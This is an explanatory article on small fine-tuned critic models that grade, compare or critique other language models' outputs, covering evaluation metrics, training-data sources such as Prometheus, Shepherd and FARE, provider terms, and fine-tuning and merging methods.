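# Small fine-tuned critic models for judging, filtering and revising language model outputs

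## What a critic model does and why people run one locally

A critic is a language model that developers have fine-tuned, meaning trained further on examples of one task, to grade or comment on the answers of another language model, called the generator. Older programs scored machine-written text by counting the words it shared with a reference answer, which works badly for open questions. *JudgeLM* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2023) gives the example of a question about how many albums a band would have made if it had made two more. The correct answer, "4", scores 0.00 on a standard word-overlap measure, while an unfinished fragment that repeats the band's name scores 0.30. The paper's critic gave the correct answer 10 and the fragment 1.

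Small critics have at most about 20 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A model of that size fits on one machine, so its owner can check answers without sending them to a commercial provider.

Suppose an online shop uses a generator to draft replies to customers, and the support team wants to check every draft before sending it. A customer writes that a kettle she bought three weeks ago has stopped working, and she wants her money back. The shop refunds faulty goods within 30 days of purchase and pays the return postage. Two drafts both promise the refund. Draft A apologises warmly but asks her to pay the postage, while Draft B is curt but includes a prepaid label.

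### The forms a judgement takes

Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Foundational Automatic Evaluators*, fit all such judgements into one scheme. The input holds a question, one or more answers, and instructions that set the kind of judgement and the standard. The output holds a critique (a written comment) and a verdict (the decision itself). The user can also ask for the verdict alone, which is faster. For the kettle, the main forms look like this:

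| Form | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Direct assessment | Message and refund policy; draft A; a rubric; a reference answer | "2 out of 5", with a reason |
| Pairwise comparison | Message and refund policy; drafts A and B; a criterion | "B", with a reason |
| Verification | Message and refund policy; draft A; a reply known to be right, if there is one | "Incorrect" |
| Written critique | Message and refund policy; draft A | "The draft asks the customer to pay the postage, but the shop pays it. Offer a prepaid label." |

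In direct assessment the critic scores one answer by itself, typically from 1 to 5. *Prometheus* (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023) gives its critic a rubric and a reference answer along with the question and the answer to be scored. The rubric states a criterion and describes what earns each score. For the shop, a 1 might mean that the draft gets both the refund and the postage wrong, and a 5 that it gets both right. The reference answer is one that would earn a 5, so the critic can compare the answer with it instead of solving the problem itself. *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024) writes direct assessment as a function, (*i*, *r*, *a*, *e*) → (*v*, *s*), where *i* is the instruction, *r* the response, *a* the reference answer, *e* the rubric, *v* the written comment and *s* a whole-number score from 1 to 5.

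In pairwise comparison, the critic takes two responses and its output *s* names the better one. The rubric contains only the criterion, since there are no scores to describe. The choice of criterion can decide the outcome, because draft A may be warmer while draft B is more accurate. Some critics also allow a tie, and JudgeLM chooses by scoring both answers and comparing the scores. According to the Prometheus paper, direct assessment is harder because the critic has no second answer to compare with. But a support team usually has only one draft, and even with two, knowing that B is better than A doesn't establish that B is fit to send.

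In verification, the critic only labels an answer "correct" or "incorrect", with or without a reference answer. In a more detailed version, common in mathematics, the answer is split into steps and the critic identifies the faulty one. When the aim is to improve the draft, the critic can write a critique without giving a score.

### Critics, reward models and prompted general models

A reward model does related work but returns only a number for each answer, say 1.3 for draft A and 2.1 for draft B. The support team would learn that B is better, but nothing about the postage. Developers mostly use reward models in training, to steer a generator towards answers that people prefer. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) calls reward models and language-model judges related but distinct, and adds that the two are converging, since developers can train a generator on a critic's preferences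 too.

A critic also differs from a general model, such as GPT-4, that is prompted to judge. The general model has not been specially trained to judge, and its user changes the task by rewriting the prompt. A critic has learned its task from examples, usually people's preferences or a stronger model's verdicts. In 2024 this training gave critics a practical advantage. Prometheus 2 reports that models without it often failed to give a score in the required format, so the researchers had to repeat the request until they got a readable one.

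That advantage has shrunk. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 general models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, none of them fine-tuned for judging. When checking answers against a reference, most models of 3 billion parameters or more returned a readable verdict over 99% of the time, though that format is easier than a paragraph followed by a score. The best verifier, Microsoft's Phi-4, was right on 89.55% of verdicts but came ninth at rating conversations from 1 to 5, so skill at one form of judgement is weak evidence of skill at another. The results also show that running a small model locally is a separate decision from fine-tuning it.

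The first well-known critics appeared within months of each other in 2023. In June, *PandaLM* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) presented a critic that picks the better of two answers, or declares a tie, and gives a reason. In August, *Shepherd* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023), by a different team, at Meta, presented a 7-billion-parameter critic trained on forum comments and feedback from paid annotators to write critiques and suggest fixes. JudgeLM and Prometheus followed in October, both trained on material that GPT-4 produced. Auto-J, from the same year, judges single answers as well as pairs and writes critiques. Its training covered 58 kinds of user request, according to *Reformatted Alignment* (2024).

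### Why run a critic locally

The makers of these critics had similar motives, one of which was cost. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024), which tested four of the five critics, names the other two: private data may leak through a provider's service, and outsiders cannot reproduce scores from a model they cannot inspect.

Privacy is one reason to run a critic locally. *Our Own Jev* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the payments company PayPal sorted about 148,000 records of engineers' sessions with coding assistants to decide which ones should train an in-house model. This is sorting transcripts rather than grading answers, but the practical problem is the same. The transcripts contain source code, internal hostnames and references to internal conversations. The team considered removing the sensitive parts and using a hosted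 service, but rejected the idea because automatic redaction misses some of them, and those would leave the company with the file. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which presents a critic that checks chatbots for psychological safety, gives the same reason for running locally. Its model has 26 billion parameters and runs on a single Mac with 48 GB of memory.

A local critic keeps the shop's customer messages private only if the rest of its system does too. If a hosted model drafts the replies, its provider has already received the customer's message, and a local critic only avoids a second disclosure.

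Running a critic locally also lets people control which version they use, which matters even when nothing is secret. A hosted model can change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's price list, for instance, has two names ending in "latest" that the company will point to newer models as they are released. Customers can often request a fixed version instead, but the provider decides how long it stays available. OpenAI is also winding down its fine-tuning service, which no longer accepts new users, so a newcomer cannot train a critic there.

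To measure how far old verdicts can drift, Weng and colleagues had two fresh runs of a leading commercial model label the same 500 sessions. The runs agreed on 376, but their shared label matched the one already on file in only 101 of those (26.9%). The team attributes the mismatch to changes in models, prompts and categories together, so the figure does not isolate the effect of a changing model. A local critic removes that one cause, because anyone can rerun *aipsy-judge* with frozen weights and fixed settings and get the same score. That score may still be wrong each time. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports that, for open critics in general, stable scores do not establish agreement with people.

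Cost was a strong argument in 2023 and is now, for occasional use, a weak one. The Prometheus team estimated at the time that grading four models, each in four sizes, on 1,000 items with GPT-4 could cost over $2,000. That figure is history. Laddha and colleagues give the formula for working out a present one: the number of verdicts, times the sum of input length × input price and output length × output price. The 2023 job needs 16,000 verdicts. Assume 3,000 tokens (word fragments) of input and 600 of output for each. At OpenAI's standard prices in late September 2026 the totals are:

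| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | 16,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $960 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $192 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $9.60 |

At these lengths, a shop that checks 1,000 drafts a day with Luna would pay about 60 cents a day. A model that reasons at length before its verdict costs more because it produces more tokens. Competition has pushed prices down. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of the previous Luna by roughly 80%, while cheap Chinese open-weight models were putting pressure on the company, as Axios reported in *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).

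Running a critic locally saves meaningful money when the volume is large and the work recurs. PayPal's commercial judge cost about $6.30 per 1,000 sessions, so one pass over all the records would have cost around $1,000 and taken some 73 hours. The in-house replacement costs about $0.06 per 1,000, or roughly $9 a pass. Much of that hundredfold difference comes from the replacement's design, since it picks from fixed options in a single step and produces no text. A critic that explains its verdicts would save less.

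### How to measure a critic's agreement

To test a critic, researchers compare its verdicts with a reference: people's verdicts, a stronger model's, or an answer key. For scores the usual measure is the Pearson correlation, a number from -1 to 1 for how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. For each answer, take how far each of the two scores lies from its own average and multiply the two distances; add up the products, then scale the sum so that a perfect straight-line match gives 1:

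*r* = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² · Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²)

Suppose people score four drafts 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the critic scores them 2, 1, 4 and 3. For each draft, multiply the two scores' deviations from their means. These products add up to 3, and dividing by the scaling term, 5, gives a correlation of 0.6.

If the critic scores the same drafts 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every score is one point too high. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) warns that correlation misses this kind of error. If the shop sends every draft that scores 4 or more, it would send one of the four based on people's scores but two based on the critic's. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark for legal reasoning in German law, therefore reports the average size of the error and the agreement on pass or fail alongside the correlation.

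Accuracy is a simpler measure, the share of verdicts that match the reference. A critic that picks the better draft in 8 of 10 pairs has an accuracy of 80%, where coin-flipping would average 50%. But a critic comparing two answers may favour whichever comes first. Consistent accuracy guards against this by testing each pair twice, with the order swapped. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) counts a pair as correct only if the critic picks the better answer both times. If a critic judges 10 pairs and is right in both orders on 6, in one order on 3, and in neither on 1, its accuracy is 75% (15 of 20 verdicts) but its consistent accuracy is 60%. Random choice averages 25% on consistent accuracy, because it has to be right twice. A critic that always picks the first answer scores 50% on plain accuracy and zero on consistent accuracy. Where a critic may declare ties, Tan and colleagues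 also count a pair as correct if the critic makes one right choice and declares one tie.

Raw agreement also misleads when one verdict is much more common than the others. If people approve 90 of 100 drafts, a critic that approves everything agrees with them 90% of the time and catches nothing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With *p*ₒ for the observed agreement and *p*ₑ for the agreement expected by chance, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives it as

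κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

For the critic that approves everything, chance agreement is also 90%, so kappa is 0. A second critic approves 90 drafts and rejects 10, five of which people also rejected. Its raw agreement is again 90%, but chance agreement is now 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%, so kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. By the same guide's rule of thumb, values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong.

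The size of the correction depends on how many categories there are and how evenly they are used. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with 80% raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.59, because one rating dominated. PayPal's two fresh runs agreed on 75.2% of sessions but had a kappa of 0.72, because chance matches are rare with 14 categories.

Agreement among people limits how high all these numbers can go, and test-makers can raise that agreement by choosing which items to include. The annotators of PandaLM's test set reached kappas of 0.85 to 0.88, but only after the researchers dropped the pairs on which annotators clearly disagreed, which left about 1,000 of the original 2,500.

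## Collecting examples to train a critic

Each training example for a critic pairs an input, such as a customer's message with a draft reply and a rubric, with the output the critic should learn to give. Inputs are easy to find, but it is hard to get correct verdicts and useful critiques for thousands of them. Developers have got these from a stronger model (the teacher model), from people, and from questions with known answers. The source determines most of the cost, which mistakes end up in the data, and sometimes what developers are allowed to do with the result.

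### A teacher model writes everything

Kim and colleagues made the training set for the first Prometheus, called the Feedback Collection, almost entirely with GPT-4. The researchers wrote only 50 rubrics themselves and built the rest in stages:

1. They showed GPT-4 four of the 50 rubrics at random and asked for a new one. They then had it paraphrase the result, so that the critic would meet similar criteria in different words. Ten rounds of this brought the total to 1,000 rubrics.
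2. For each rubric, GPT-4 wrote 20 user requests that suit it, or 20,000 in all. The match matters because a rubric about whether a text is formal enough to send to one's boss is useless on a maths problem. With each request GPT-4 also wrote a reference answer worth a 5.
3. For each request, GPT-4 wrote five more answers, one for each score from 1 to 5, and feedback explaining each score. That makes 100,000 answers with feedback, 20,000 per score.

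In the kettle case, GPT-4 would receive the customer's message, a rubric on accuracy and an instruction to write a reply that deserves a score of 2. This is the reverse of grading, since the score comes before the answer. The researchers split the work into separate requests. When they asked for all the parts at once, the answers for different scores were very similar.

The equal number of answers per score keeps the critic from learning to favor one score. If most training answers had earned a 5, the critic could do well in training by guessing 5. Existing data is often unbalanced in this way. The same team trained a comparison model on FLASK, a set of model answers scored on 12 general criteria such as readability, and found that the scores were concentrated at 5. Balancing the scores reduced the set from 67,500 answers to 30,000.

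The answers also had to be similar in length, because language models that act as judges tend to score longer answers higher. If the better training answers were also longer, a critic could learn to measure length instead of quality. The researchers therefore counted the sentences in each reference answer and told GPT-4 to write the other answers with the same number. Most answers were about 200 tokens long at every score.

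The reference answers were the most valuable part of each example. Training a 7-billion-parameter Prometheus without them lowered its correlation with the intended scores from 0.847 to 0.626 on test items that the team had built like the training data but with new rubrics. Leaving out the rubrics lowered it only to 0.745.

Cost is a minor obstacle to this method. If each of the 100,000 answers takes 1,000 input tokens and 400 output tokens, that step would cost about $600 with GPT-6 Sol and $3,000 with GPT-6 Astra at the September 2026 prices given earlier.

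The larger problem is that the scores may be wrong. Each one is the score the researchers asked GPT-4 to write an answer for, and nobody graded the finished answers. When the team later had GPT-4 grade test answers made the same way, its grades correlated with the intended scores at only about 0.74. Unsteady grading could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it, since repeated gradings by the same version of GPT-4 correlated at 0.84 to 0.95 on answers from ordinary generators. So a fair number of the answers labeled 2 may deserve a 3, and the critic learns from them as if they were 2s. Prometheus itself reached 0.86 on the test where GPT-4 reached 0.74, which shows that it had learned to recover the intended scores, not that it judges better than GPT-4.

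Invented requests can also differ from real ones. Those in the Feedback Collection are long and detailed, like one from a city planner asking for a new solution to traffic congestion and air pollution. Public test sets contain shorter questions, such as a request to explain quantum mechanics. Kim and colleagues suspect that this mismatch is one reason Prometheus fell behind GPT-4 on those sets. A critic also picks up its teacher's judging biases along with its knowledge.

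For Prometheus 2, Kim and colleagues turned the same answers into pairs. Five answers to one request make ten pairs, so 20,000 requests give the 200,000 items of the Preference Collection. The answer with the higher intended score wins, so the pairs needed new comments but no new verdicts. The researchers told GPT-4 which answer had won and asked it to explain why, comparing the two directly instead of describing them one after the other. The winner is "A" in half the items and "B" in the rest, for the same reason that each score appeared equally often in the earlier data.

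Five annotators with a background in language processing checked 200 of these comments. They found 99.5% consistent with the verdict and 98.5% relevant to the criterion, and in 88% of cases they preferred the new comment to the two old ones joined together. This is good evidence that the comments are sound but little evidence that the verdicts are correct, since those still rest on the intended scores. In four in ten pairs, the two answers are only one point apart, so the verdict can be wrong if just one answer missed its intended score.

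Later work still fits the criteria to the request. *Praetor* (Leng, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained a critic on criteria specific to each item. The critic works in two languages, while the Preference Collection is in English only.

### People write the critiques

To train Shepherd, Wang and colleagues started with online discussions in which people criticise each other's answers. They took these from Stack Exchange, a network of 173 question-and-answer communities, and from 16 fairly serious sections of Reddit, such as those for historians, engineers and cooks. They used the post as the question, a direct comment on it as the answer, and a reply to that comment as the critique.

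Most replies are not critiques. They are jokes, thanks or further questions. The team wanted replies that either improve on a mostly correct answer or point out an error in a wrong one, and it searched for them by keyword. It also kept replies after which the author had edited the answer, since an edit suggests that the reply had a point. A reply can still be mistaken, so the team then applied thresholds to the votes, counting upvotes minus downvotes:

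| Kind of reply | Examples of keywords | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is mostly right; reply adds to it | "agree", "indeed", "that's right" | Answer at least 10, reply at least 2 |
| Answer is wrong; reply identifies the error | "wrong", "incorrect", "disagree" | Reply more than 2, and more than the answer |

The researchers kept only the reply with the most votes from each post. They also removed offensive language and anything with links, images or video, which a text-only model could not process.

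Using votes takes less work than checking examples, but votes are an imperfect substitute because they measure community approval. That approval may be close to the truth in a well-run physics forum, but it may not be elsewhere.

For cleaner material the team hired an annotation company, which quoted $8 per example. The annotators, native English speakers with strong writing skills, saw a question, a correct answer and a candidate answer, and described any errors in the candidate. The questions came from ten public datasets covering arithmetic, logic, common sense and summarising. Some of the datasets already contained wrong answers. For the others, two open models, LLaMA-65B and LIMA-30B, wrote the candidates.

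Under the guidelines, a critique had to locate the error and explain it. In one example, the candidate answer divides 48 by 2 and gets 22. "48/2=24" is a bad critique because it corrects the calculation without explaining anything. "Missing steps" is also bad because it names a type of error without saying where it is. A good critique says that the first step is wrong, gives the right value and carries it through to the final answer.

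After removing items with faulty or overly complex material, the team had 1,317 annotated examples. Together with the forum data they made about 8,000. One example of each kind shows the difference:

| | Noisy: Stack Overflow | Clean: paid annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will Internet Explorer support rounded corners (the "border-radius" setting)? | How do you make clay from cornstarch and baking soda? |
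| Answer | Not in version 8, and nobody has announced plans beyond that. | Mix one cup of cornstarch with 1.5 cups of "baking power", add water and heat. |
| Critique | "You are obviously wrong", because version 9 should support it. The writer then begs someone to kill the browser. | The answer names the wrong ingredient. It probably means baking powder, but the recipe needs baking soda. |

The forum reply contains a real correction, but a critic that learns from it may also learn its tone. Wang and colleagues found the forum data more varied and informative than the annotations, though less formal. They also trained versions of Shepherd on all the forum data plus 100, 600 or 1,300 annotated examples, and the critiques improved as the number of annotated examples rose. GPT-4 judged the critiques on only 52 questions, so the direction of the result is more trustworthy than its size.

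A comparison with SelFee, an earlier critic, also supports choosing data carefully. Both critics started from the same 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, but SelFee's training set had 178,000 examples obtained from ChatGPT, more than 20 times as many as Shepherd's. Human raters still preferred Shepherd's critiques, with a win rate of 59.7%. The two datasets differ in more than quality and size, so this doesn't prove that critiques written by people are better in general. Shepherd also called good answers bad, or bad answers good, more often than ChatGPT did. Training mostly on popular replies may explain this, but the researchers did not trace the cause.

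At the quoted price, the 1,317 annotations cost at least $10,536, and more if the company also charged for the discarded ones. A set of 100,000 would cost $800,000. Only one person annotated each example, with some quality checks, so we cannot tell from the data how often two annotators would have disagreed. A third of the annotated examples (431) come from one set of school arithmetic problems, because a team that buys only a thousand or so examples can cover few subjects well.

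### Known answers supply the labels

If a question has a known answer, that answer can be used to label any number of attempts without a teacher model or an annotator. Xu and colleagues relied on this for much of the data behind FARE, a pair of critics with 8 and 20 billion parameters that Salesforce released in 2025. About 1.4 million of the 2.5 million training samples came from existing datasets, labeled by people or leading models. They preferred datasets from 2024 or later, because these contain answers from recent generators, and wrote rubrics for each source to match the instructions its annotators had followed. But the existing data was mostly about chat and included little verification or hard reasoning, so they produced the other 1.1 million samples themselves.

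One way to create training examples is to damage correct outputs. This works well for tool calls, the structured commands a model uses to operate other software. Suppose a shop's assistant can issue refunds, and the correct call contains order number 1042 and the amount 39.90. A short program can delete the order number, replace the amount with a word, add an argument that the tool doesn't accept or break the punctuation. Each damaged version is certainly wrong, and the program can record the error it introduced. The original and a damaged copy form a pair in which the better call is known, and each can also be used alone as a "correct" or "incorrect" example.

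The other technique is to collect mistakes that generators make themselves, which are more natural than mistakes inserted by a program. The researchers took questions with known answers, mostly in mathematics and logic, and sampled up to 20 responses to each from a range of generators. They then marked each response right or wrong using the answer key. If 12 of 20 responses are right, the question yields 20 examples for verification and up to 96 pairs of one right and one wrong response (12 × 8). The researchers used 12 generators from six model families, some weak and some strong, so that the critic would see many styles of error.

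Labels based on answer keys are far more dependable than a teacher's intended scores, but they cover less. If the key covers only the final answer, a response with a faulty middle step and the right result is labeled "correct". FARE's training set therefore also includes separate data, all of it mathematical, in which the label marks the faulty step. Tone, tact and clarity have no answer key. They usually need direct assessment, which makes up the smallest share of FARE's data.

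An answer key also provides a verdict without a critique. Xu and colleagues supplied the missing critiques during training by having the critic write its own and keeping those that led to the right verdict. This takes little human work, but nobody checks the reasoning, so a poor critique with a correct verdict can stay in the training data.

### Where an outside model enters

Commercial models had a part in building all four critics:

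| Critic | Part played by a commercial model during construction |
|---|---|
| Prometheus | GPT-4 wrote 950 of the 1,000 rubrics and all the requests, answers and feedback |
| Prometheus 2 | The same, plus GPT-4's 200,000 comparisons |
| Shepherd | GPT-4 chose the final version from three candidates |
| FARE | GPT-4o and two versions of GPT-4.1 wrote some of the responses for judging; leading models labelled some of the existing data |

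An owner can therefore run Prometheus for years without sending any data to OpenAI, but its scores will still reflect GPT-4's 2023 standards for what counts as a "2" or a "4".

Shepherd depends much less on a commercial model. The team saved a version of Shepherd every 50 training steps, 60 in all, and tested them on 20 held-out examples. The researchers picked the best three by reading the critiques, and GPT-4 chose the final one. Someone who wants to avoid commercial models could have a person make that last choice by reading 60 critiques, 20 from each version.

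In FARE's synthetic data, commercial models mostly supply the responses to be judged and the labels come from an answer key, so a mistake by GPT-4o becomes a useful example of a wrong answer. In the Feedback Collection, GPT-4 supplies the judgements themselves, so the critic is trained to repeat its mistakes. The smaller version of FARE still began its training on another model's judgements, but they came from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model that anyone can run privately.

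A shop can also lose the privacy benefit of a local critic if it sends real customer messages to a hosted teacher for labeling. Kim and colleagues avoided this because they used requests generated by GPT-4. A shop could also use generated requests, or run an open teacher on its own hardware.

### What providers' terms allow

A builder who trains on a commercial model's output also needs permission to do so. OpenAI (2023) forbade customers to use its output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" in terms dated 14 March, seven months before Prometheus appeared. The rule is still in OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover consumers and also ban extracting output automatically, so a ChatGPT account is unsuitable for generating thousands of examples. The *Business Terms* forbid using output to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products and services, but qualify the ban. OpenAI's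 services agreement has a similar ban "except for a Permitted Exception".

Whether a critic competes with OpenAI is open to argument. A general critic that people download to avoid paying for GPT-4's verdicts plainly replaces something OpenAI sells. A critic that only checks one shop's refund emails looks much less like a competitor, though it also replaces paid requests. Before generating the data, a company should read how its contract defines the exception and ask the provider if the answer is unclear.

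Prometheus 2 deals with this by treating the model and its training data separately. It releases the model under the Apache 2.0 licence and says it can be used commercially. It describes the dataset, the Preference Collection, as subject to OpenAI's terms and intended for research. Someone who downloads the finished critic therefore faces different terms from someone who trains a new one on the dataset, even if the two critics end up nearly identical.

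Other providers have their own terms, which a builder has to check for each teacher. Running an open model locally involves no service contract, but some model licences also restrict what people may do with the output.

### Choosing a source for a given task

None of these teams trained the same model on equal amounts of data from each source, so their experiments don't show which source is best. The choice depends mainly on whether there is a way to check that an answer is right.

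When a program or an answer key can check an output, known answers are the obvious source of labels for training a critic. This works for mathematics, code that has tests, tool calls and questions about fixed facts. The labels cost almost nothing, and errors in them are easier to find than errors in a teacher model's labels.

For criteria that have no answer key, such as politeness or suitability for children, a teacher model can produce examples of every score for far less than annotators would charge. The builder should spend some of the savings on checking the scores. The 200-item check for Prometheus 2 is a good example to follow if the annotators also score the answers themselves, without seeing the intended scores.

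Human annotators are worth paying for when a mistake takes special knowledge to spot, or when the critique has to help someone fix the answer. The Shepherd results suggest collecting a larger, rougher set first and using human annotators for the last thousand or so examples.

A critic's training examples should be as varied as the judgments it will make, so a team that will only judge one kind of answer should collect that kind. Kim and colleagues trained a comparison model on 30,000 FLASK answers and only 12 criteria. On other FLASK questions, its scores had a correlation of 0.517 with GPT-4's, against 0.467 for Prometheus, which had more than three times as much training data. On 80 general questions, each with its own rubric, the comparison model's correlation fell to 0.307, while Prometheus's was 0.466.

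Training can also start from an existing critic. Xu and colleagues trained the 20-billion-parameter FARE further on 15,000 pairs of programming answers, and its consistent accuracy at judging the quality of software tests rose by another 10.48 percentage points.

The kettle shop could combine all three sources. Its refund rules are fixed, so it can take replies that staff have approved and alter one fact in each, such as changing 30 days to 14 or asking the customer to pay the postage. FARE did this with tool calls, not letters, so someone should read a sample to check that the altered replies are still natural and actually wrong. For tone, an open teacher model on the shop's own machine can write replies at each score. If staff already correct drafts before sending them, the shop has its own version of Shepherd's edit history, because comparing each draft with the reply that was sent shows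 what an experienced person thought needed fixing.

Before training, the shop should set aside a few hundred real drafts for its staff to score, and keep them out of the training data. Xu and colleagues searched their data for word sequences that also appeared in their test questions, to keep the tests fair. The shop can get much of the same protection by training on older messages and testing on newer ones.

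## Training the critic

Training adjusts a general language model's parameters until its judgements match the examples. Some methods need a written critique for each example, which the critic learns to imitate. Others need only the correct verdict, and the critic writes its own critiques during training.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning teaches the critic to predict the output of each training example one token at a time. For an input *x* and an output *y*, training lowers the loss

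*L*(θ) = −Σₜ log π_θ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ₋₁)

where θ stands for the parameters and π_θ is the probability the model gives to the next token. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next.

Prometheus writes its feedback first, then the marker "[RESULT]", then the score. Because a language model writes from left to right, putting the score last lets it depend on the feedback. The marker lets a program find the score, and Kim and colleagues also found the marker important for keeping the output from breaking down.

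The loss covers only the feedback and the score. A model also trained to predict the input judged poorly. The paper doesn't explain why, but inputs are much longer than outputs here, so most of the training would have gone into predicting rubrics and requests. When adapting general fine-tuning code, it's worth checking which tokens it includes in the loss.

Wang and colleagues trained Shepherd in the same way, starting from LLaMA-7B. They used a learning rate of 1e-5, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, and a batch size of 64, the number of examples used for each adjustment. Training ran for 3,000 steps, and the learning rate rose gradually over the first 2,000. That comes to 192,000 examples counting repeats, or about 24 passes over a set of roughly 8,000. A model can start to memorise its training data with this much repetition, which is a good reason to save many versions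 and compare them, as the team did. Prometheus 2 used the same learning rate but made only one pass over its much larger datasets.

A machine that can run a critic may not have enough memory to train it. At 16 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 GB. Full training usually needs around 16 bytes per parameter, or about 112 GB before counting the text itself, because the optimiser (the program that adjusts the parameters) keeps several extra numbers for each one. Kim and colleagues used eight graphics processors (GPUs) with 80 GB each to train Prometheus. LoRA needs less memory because it freezes the original parameters and trains small added matrices. Kim and colleagues used it for the larger version of Prometheus 2.

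### Which parts of an example matter

The 7-billion-parameter Prometheus did worse on new rubrics when its training examples lacked rubrics or reference answers. Kim and colleagues also trained a version without written feedback, and measured how closely every version's scores matched GPT-4's on Vicuna Bench, a set of 80 general questions.

| Version of Prometheus 7B | Correlation, new rubrics | Correlation, Vicuna Bench |
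|---|---|---|
| Full training example | 0.847 | 0.457 |
| Without the rubric | 0.745 | 0.355 |
| Without written feedback | 0.673 | 0.413 |
| Without the reference answer | 0.626 | 0.349 |

The rubric and the reference answer clearly help on both tests. Written feedback helps a great deal on the new rubrics, but it adds only 0.044 on Vicuna Bench, which could be chance with 320 answers. Part of the case for training on written feedback is therefore that people can read it. A team that only wants to block bad drafts has less reason to train on it than one whose staff will use the comments to fix the drafts.

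The choice of starting model mattered less. Prometheus started from Llama-2-Chat, a version of Llama 2 already trained to follow instructions. Starting from plain Llama 2 lowered the correlation on new rubrics from 0.847 to 0.818. Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 for programming, did worst on that test (0.761) but best on Vicuna Bench (0.470), so builders should compare starting models on their own test sets.

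Starting from a model with more training doesn't always make a better critic. Xu and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B had already been trained too much to be a good starting point for FARE. They started from the base model instead, and first gave it one round of training on judgements from a larger open model.

### Merging two critics into one

A team may want one critic that can both score single answers and compare pairs. The obvious approach is to mix the two kinds of example and train on everything, but in Prometheus 2 this made scoring worse. Kim and colleagues instead trained two copies of the same model, one on scores and one on pairs, and then combined their parameters. In the simplest version, linear merging, each parameter of the final critic is a weighted average:

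θ_final = α × θ_d + (1 − α) × θ_p

Here θ_d comes from the critic trained on direct assessment and θ_p from the one trained on pairwise comparison. With α = 0.5, a parameter that is 0.20 in one critic and 0.30 in the other becomes 0.25. This works only when both critics have the same structure, and it works best when they share a starting model, because corresponding parameters then still have similar functions.

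The released models used a variant called DARE-Linear, which merges the changes made by training:

1. For each critic, subtract the starting model's parameters from the trained ones. The result shows how far training moved each parameter.
2. Set a random share of these changes to zero.
3. Enlarge the remaining changes to make up for the loss. If one in ten survives, multiply the survivors by ten.
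4. Take the weighted average of the two sets of changes and add it to the starting model.

Fine-tuning makes many small, redundant changes to a model's parameters, so a critic can lose most of them and still work. Removing these changes also makes the two sets of changes overlap on fewer parameters, so there are fewer places where they can conflict.

The paper is inconsistent about how the 7-billion-parameter model was merged. According to the text, the merge used DARE-Linear, but the table of settings lists plain linear merging with α = 0.5. The model's main scores match those given for DARE-Linear in a separate comparison of merging methods. The discrepancy matters little, because the two methods differed in that comparison by only 0.008 in average correlation and 0.38 percentage points in pairwise accuracy.

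Merging itself made a larger difference. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model. Correlations are with GPT-4's scores, averaged over three tests, and accuracy is averaged over three sets of human preferences.

| Training | Average correlation, direct assessment | Average accuracy, pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompting only) | 0.417 | 64.06% |
| Scores only | 0.539 | 64.82% |
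| Pairs only | – | 72.61% |
| Both kinds mixed together | 0.485 | 73.06% |
| Two critics, merged | 0.624 | 73.50% |

The 0.624 average includes a doubtful number. It uses a correlation of 0.659 for the merged critic on FLASK, one of the three tests, but in the paper's main results that critic's correlation is 0.617 and 0.659 belongs to the larger model. With 0.617, the average falls to 0.610, still well ahead of the other methods. In pairwise comparison, merging beat mixed training by less than half a point, so at this size the benefit is almost entirely in scoring. For the larger Prometheus 2, merging also improved pairwise comparison, by nearly four points.

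Averaging models often helps by cancelling out their individual errors, so Kim and colleagues tested whether that explained the result. They merged two critics trained on the same format with different random seeds. Two merged scoring critics reached 0.517, slightly below the 0.539 of a single one. The benefit therefore seems to come from combining the two formats, though the researchers say they can't fully explain why.

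A builder who already has two critics fine-tuned from the same model can try merging them in an afternoon, since merging involves no further training. The merged critic needs testing before use, because task arithmetic, one of the methods tried, often produced a critic that gave a score when asked which of two outputs was better.

### Rejection sampling: keeping the judgements that turn out right

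FARE, as mentioned earlier, learned from critiques that it had written itself. Xu and colleagues preferred these to a teacher model's critiques, whose style and reasoning may differ from anything the small critic would produce. They divided their 2.5 million examples into large batches and repeated these steps for each batch:

1. For every input, the current critic writes four judgements, with enough randomness that they differ.
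2. A program compares each verdict with the known correct one.
3. If any of the four are correct, the program keeps one of them at random. If none are, it drops the example.
4. The critic trains on the judgements that remain, and the updated critic moves on to the next batch.

The update in the last step is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the selected set *D*ₜ, starting from the current parameters θₜ:

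θₜ₊₁ = arg max_θ Σ log π_θ(*y* | *x*), summed over all (*x*, *y*) in *D*ₜ

The new parameters are those that make the kept judgements most probable. The 8-billion-parameter critic was trained in about 50 rounds with batches of 50,000 examples, and the 20-billion-parameter critic in about 10 rounds with batches of 250,000. Larger batches save time because the system switches less often between writing judgements and training on them, but the critic then learns from judgements written by older versions of itself.

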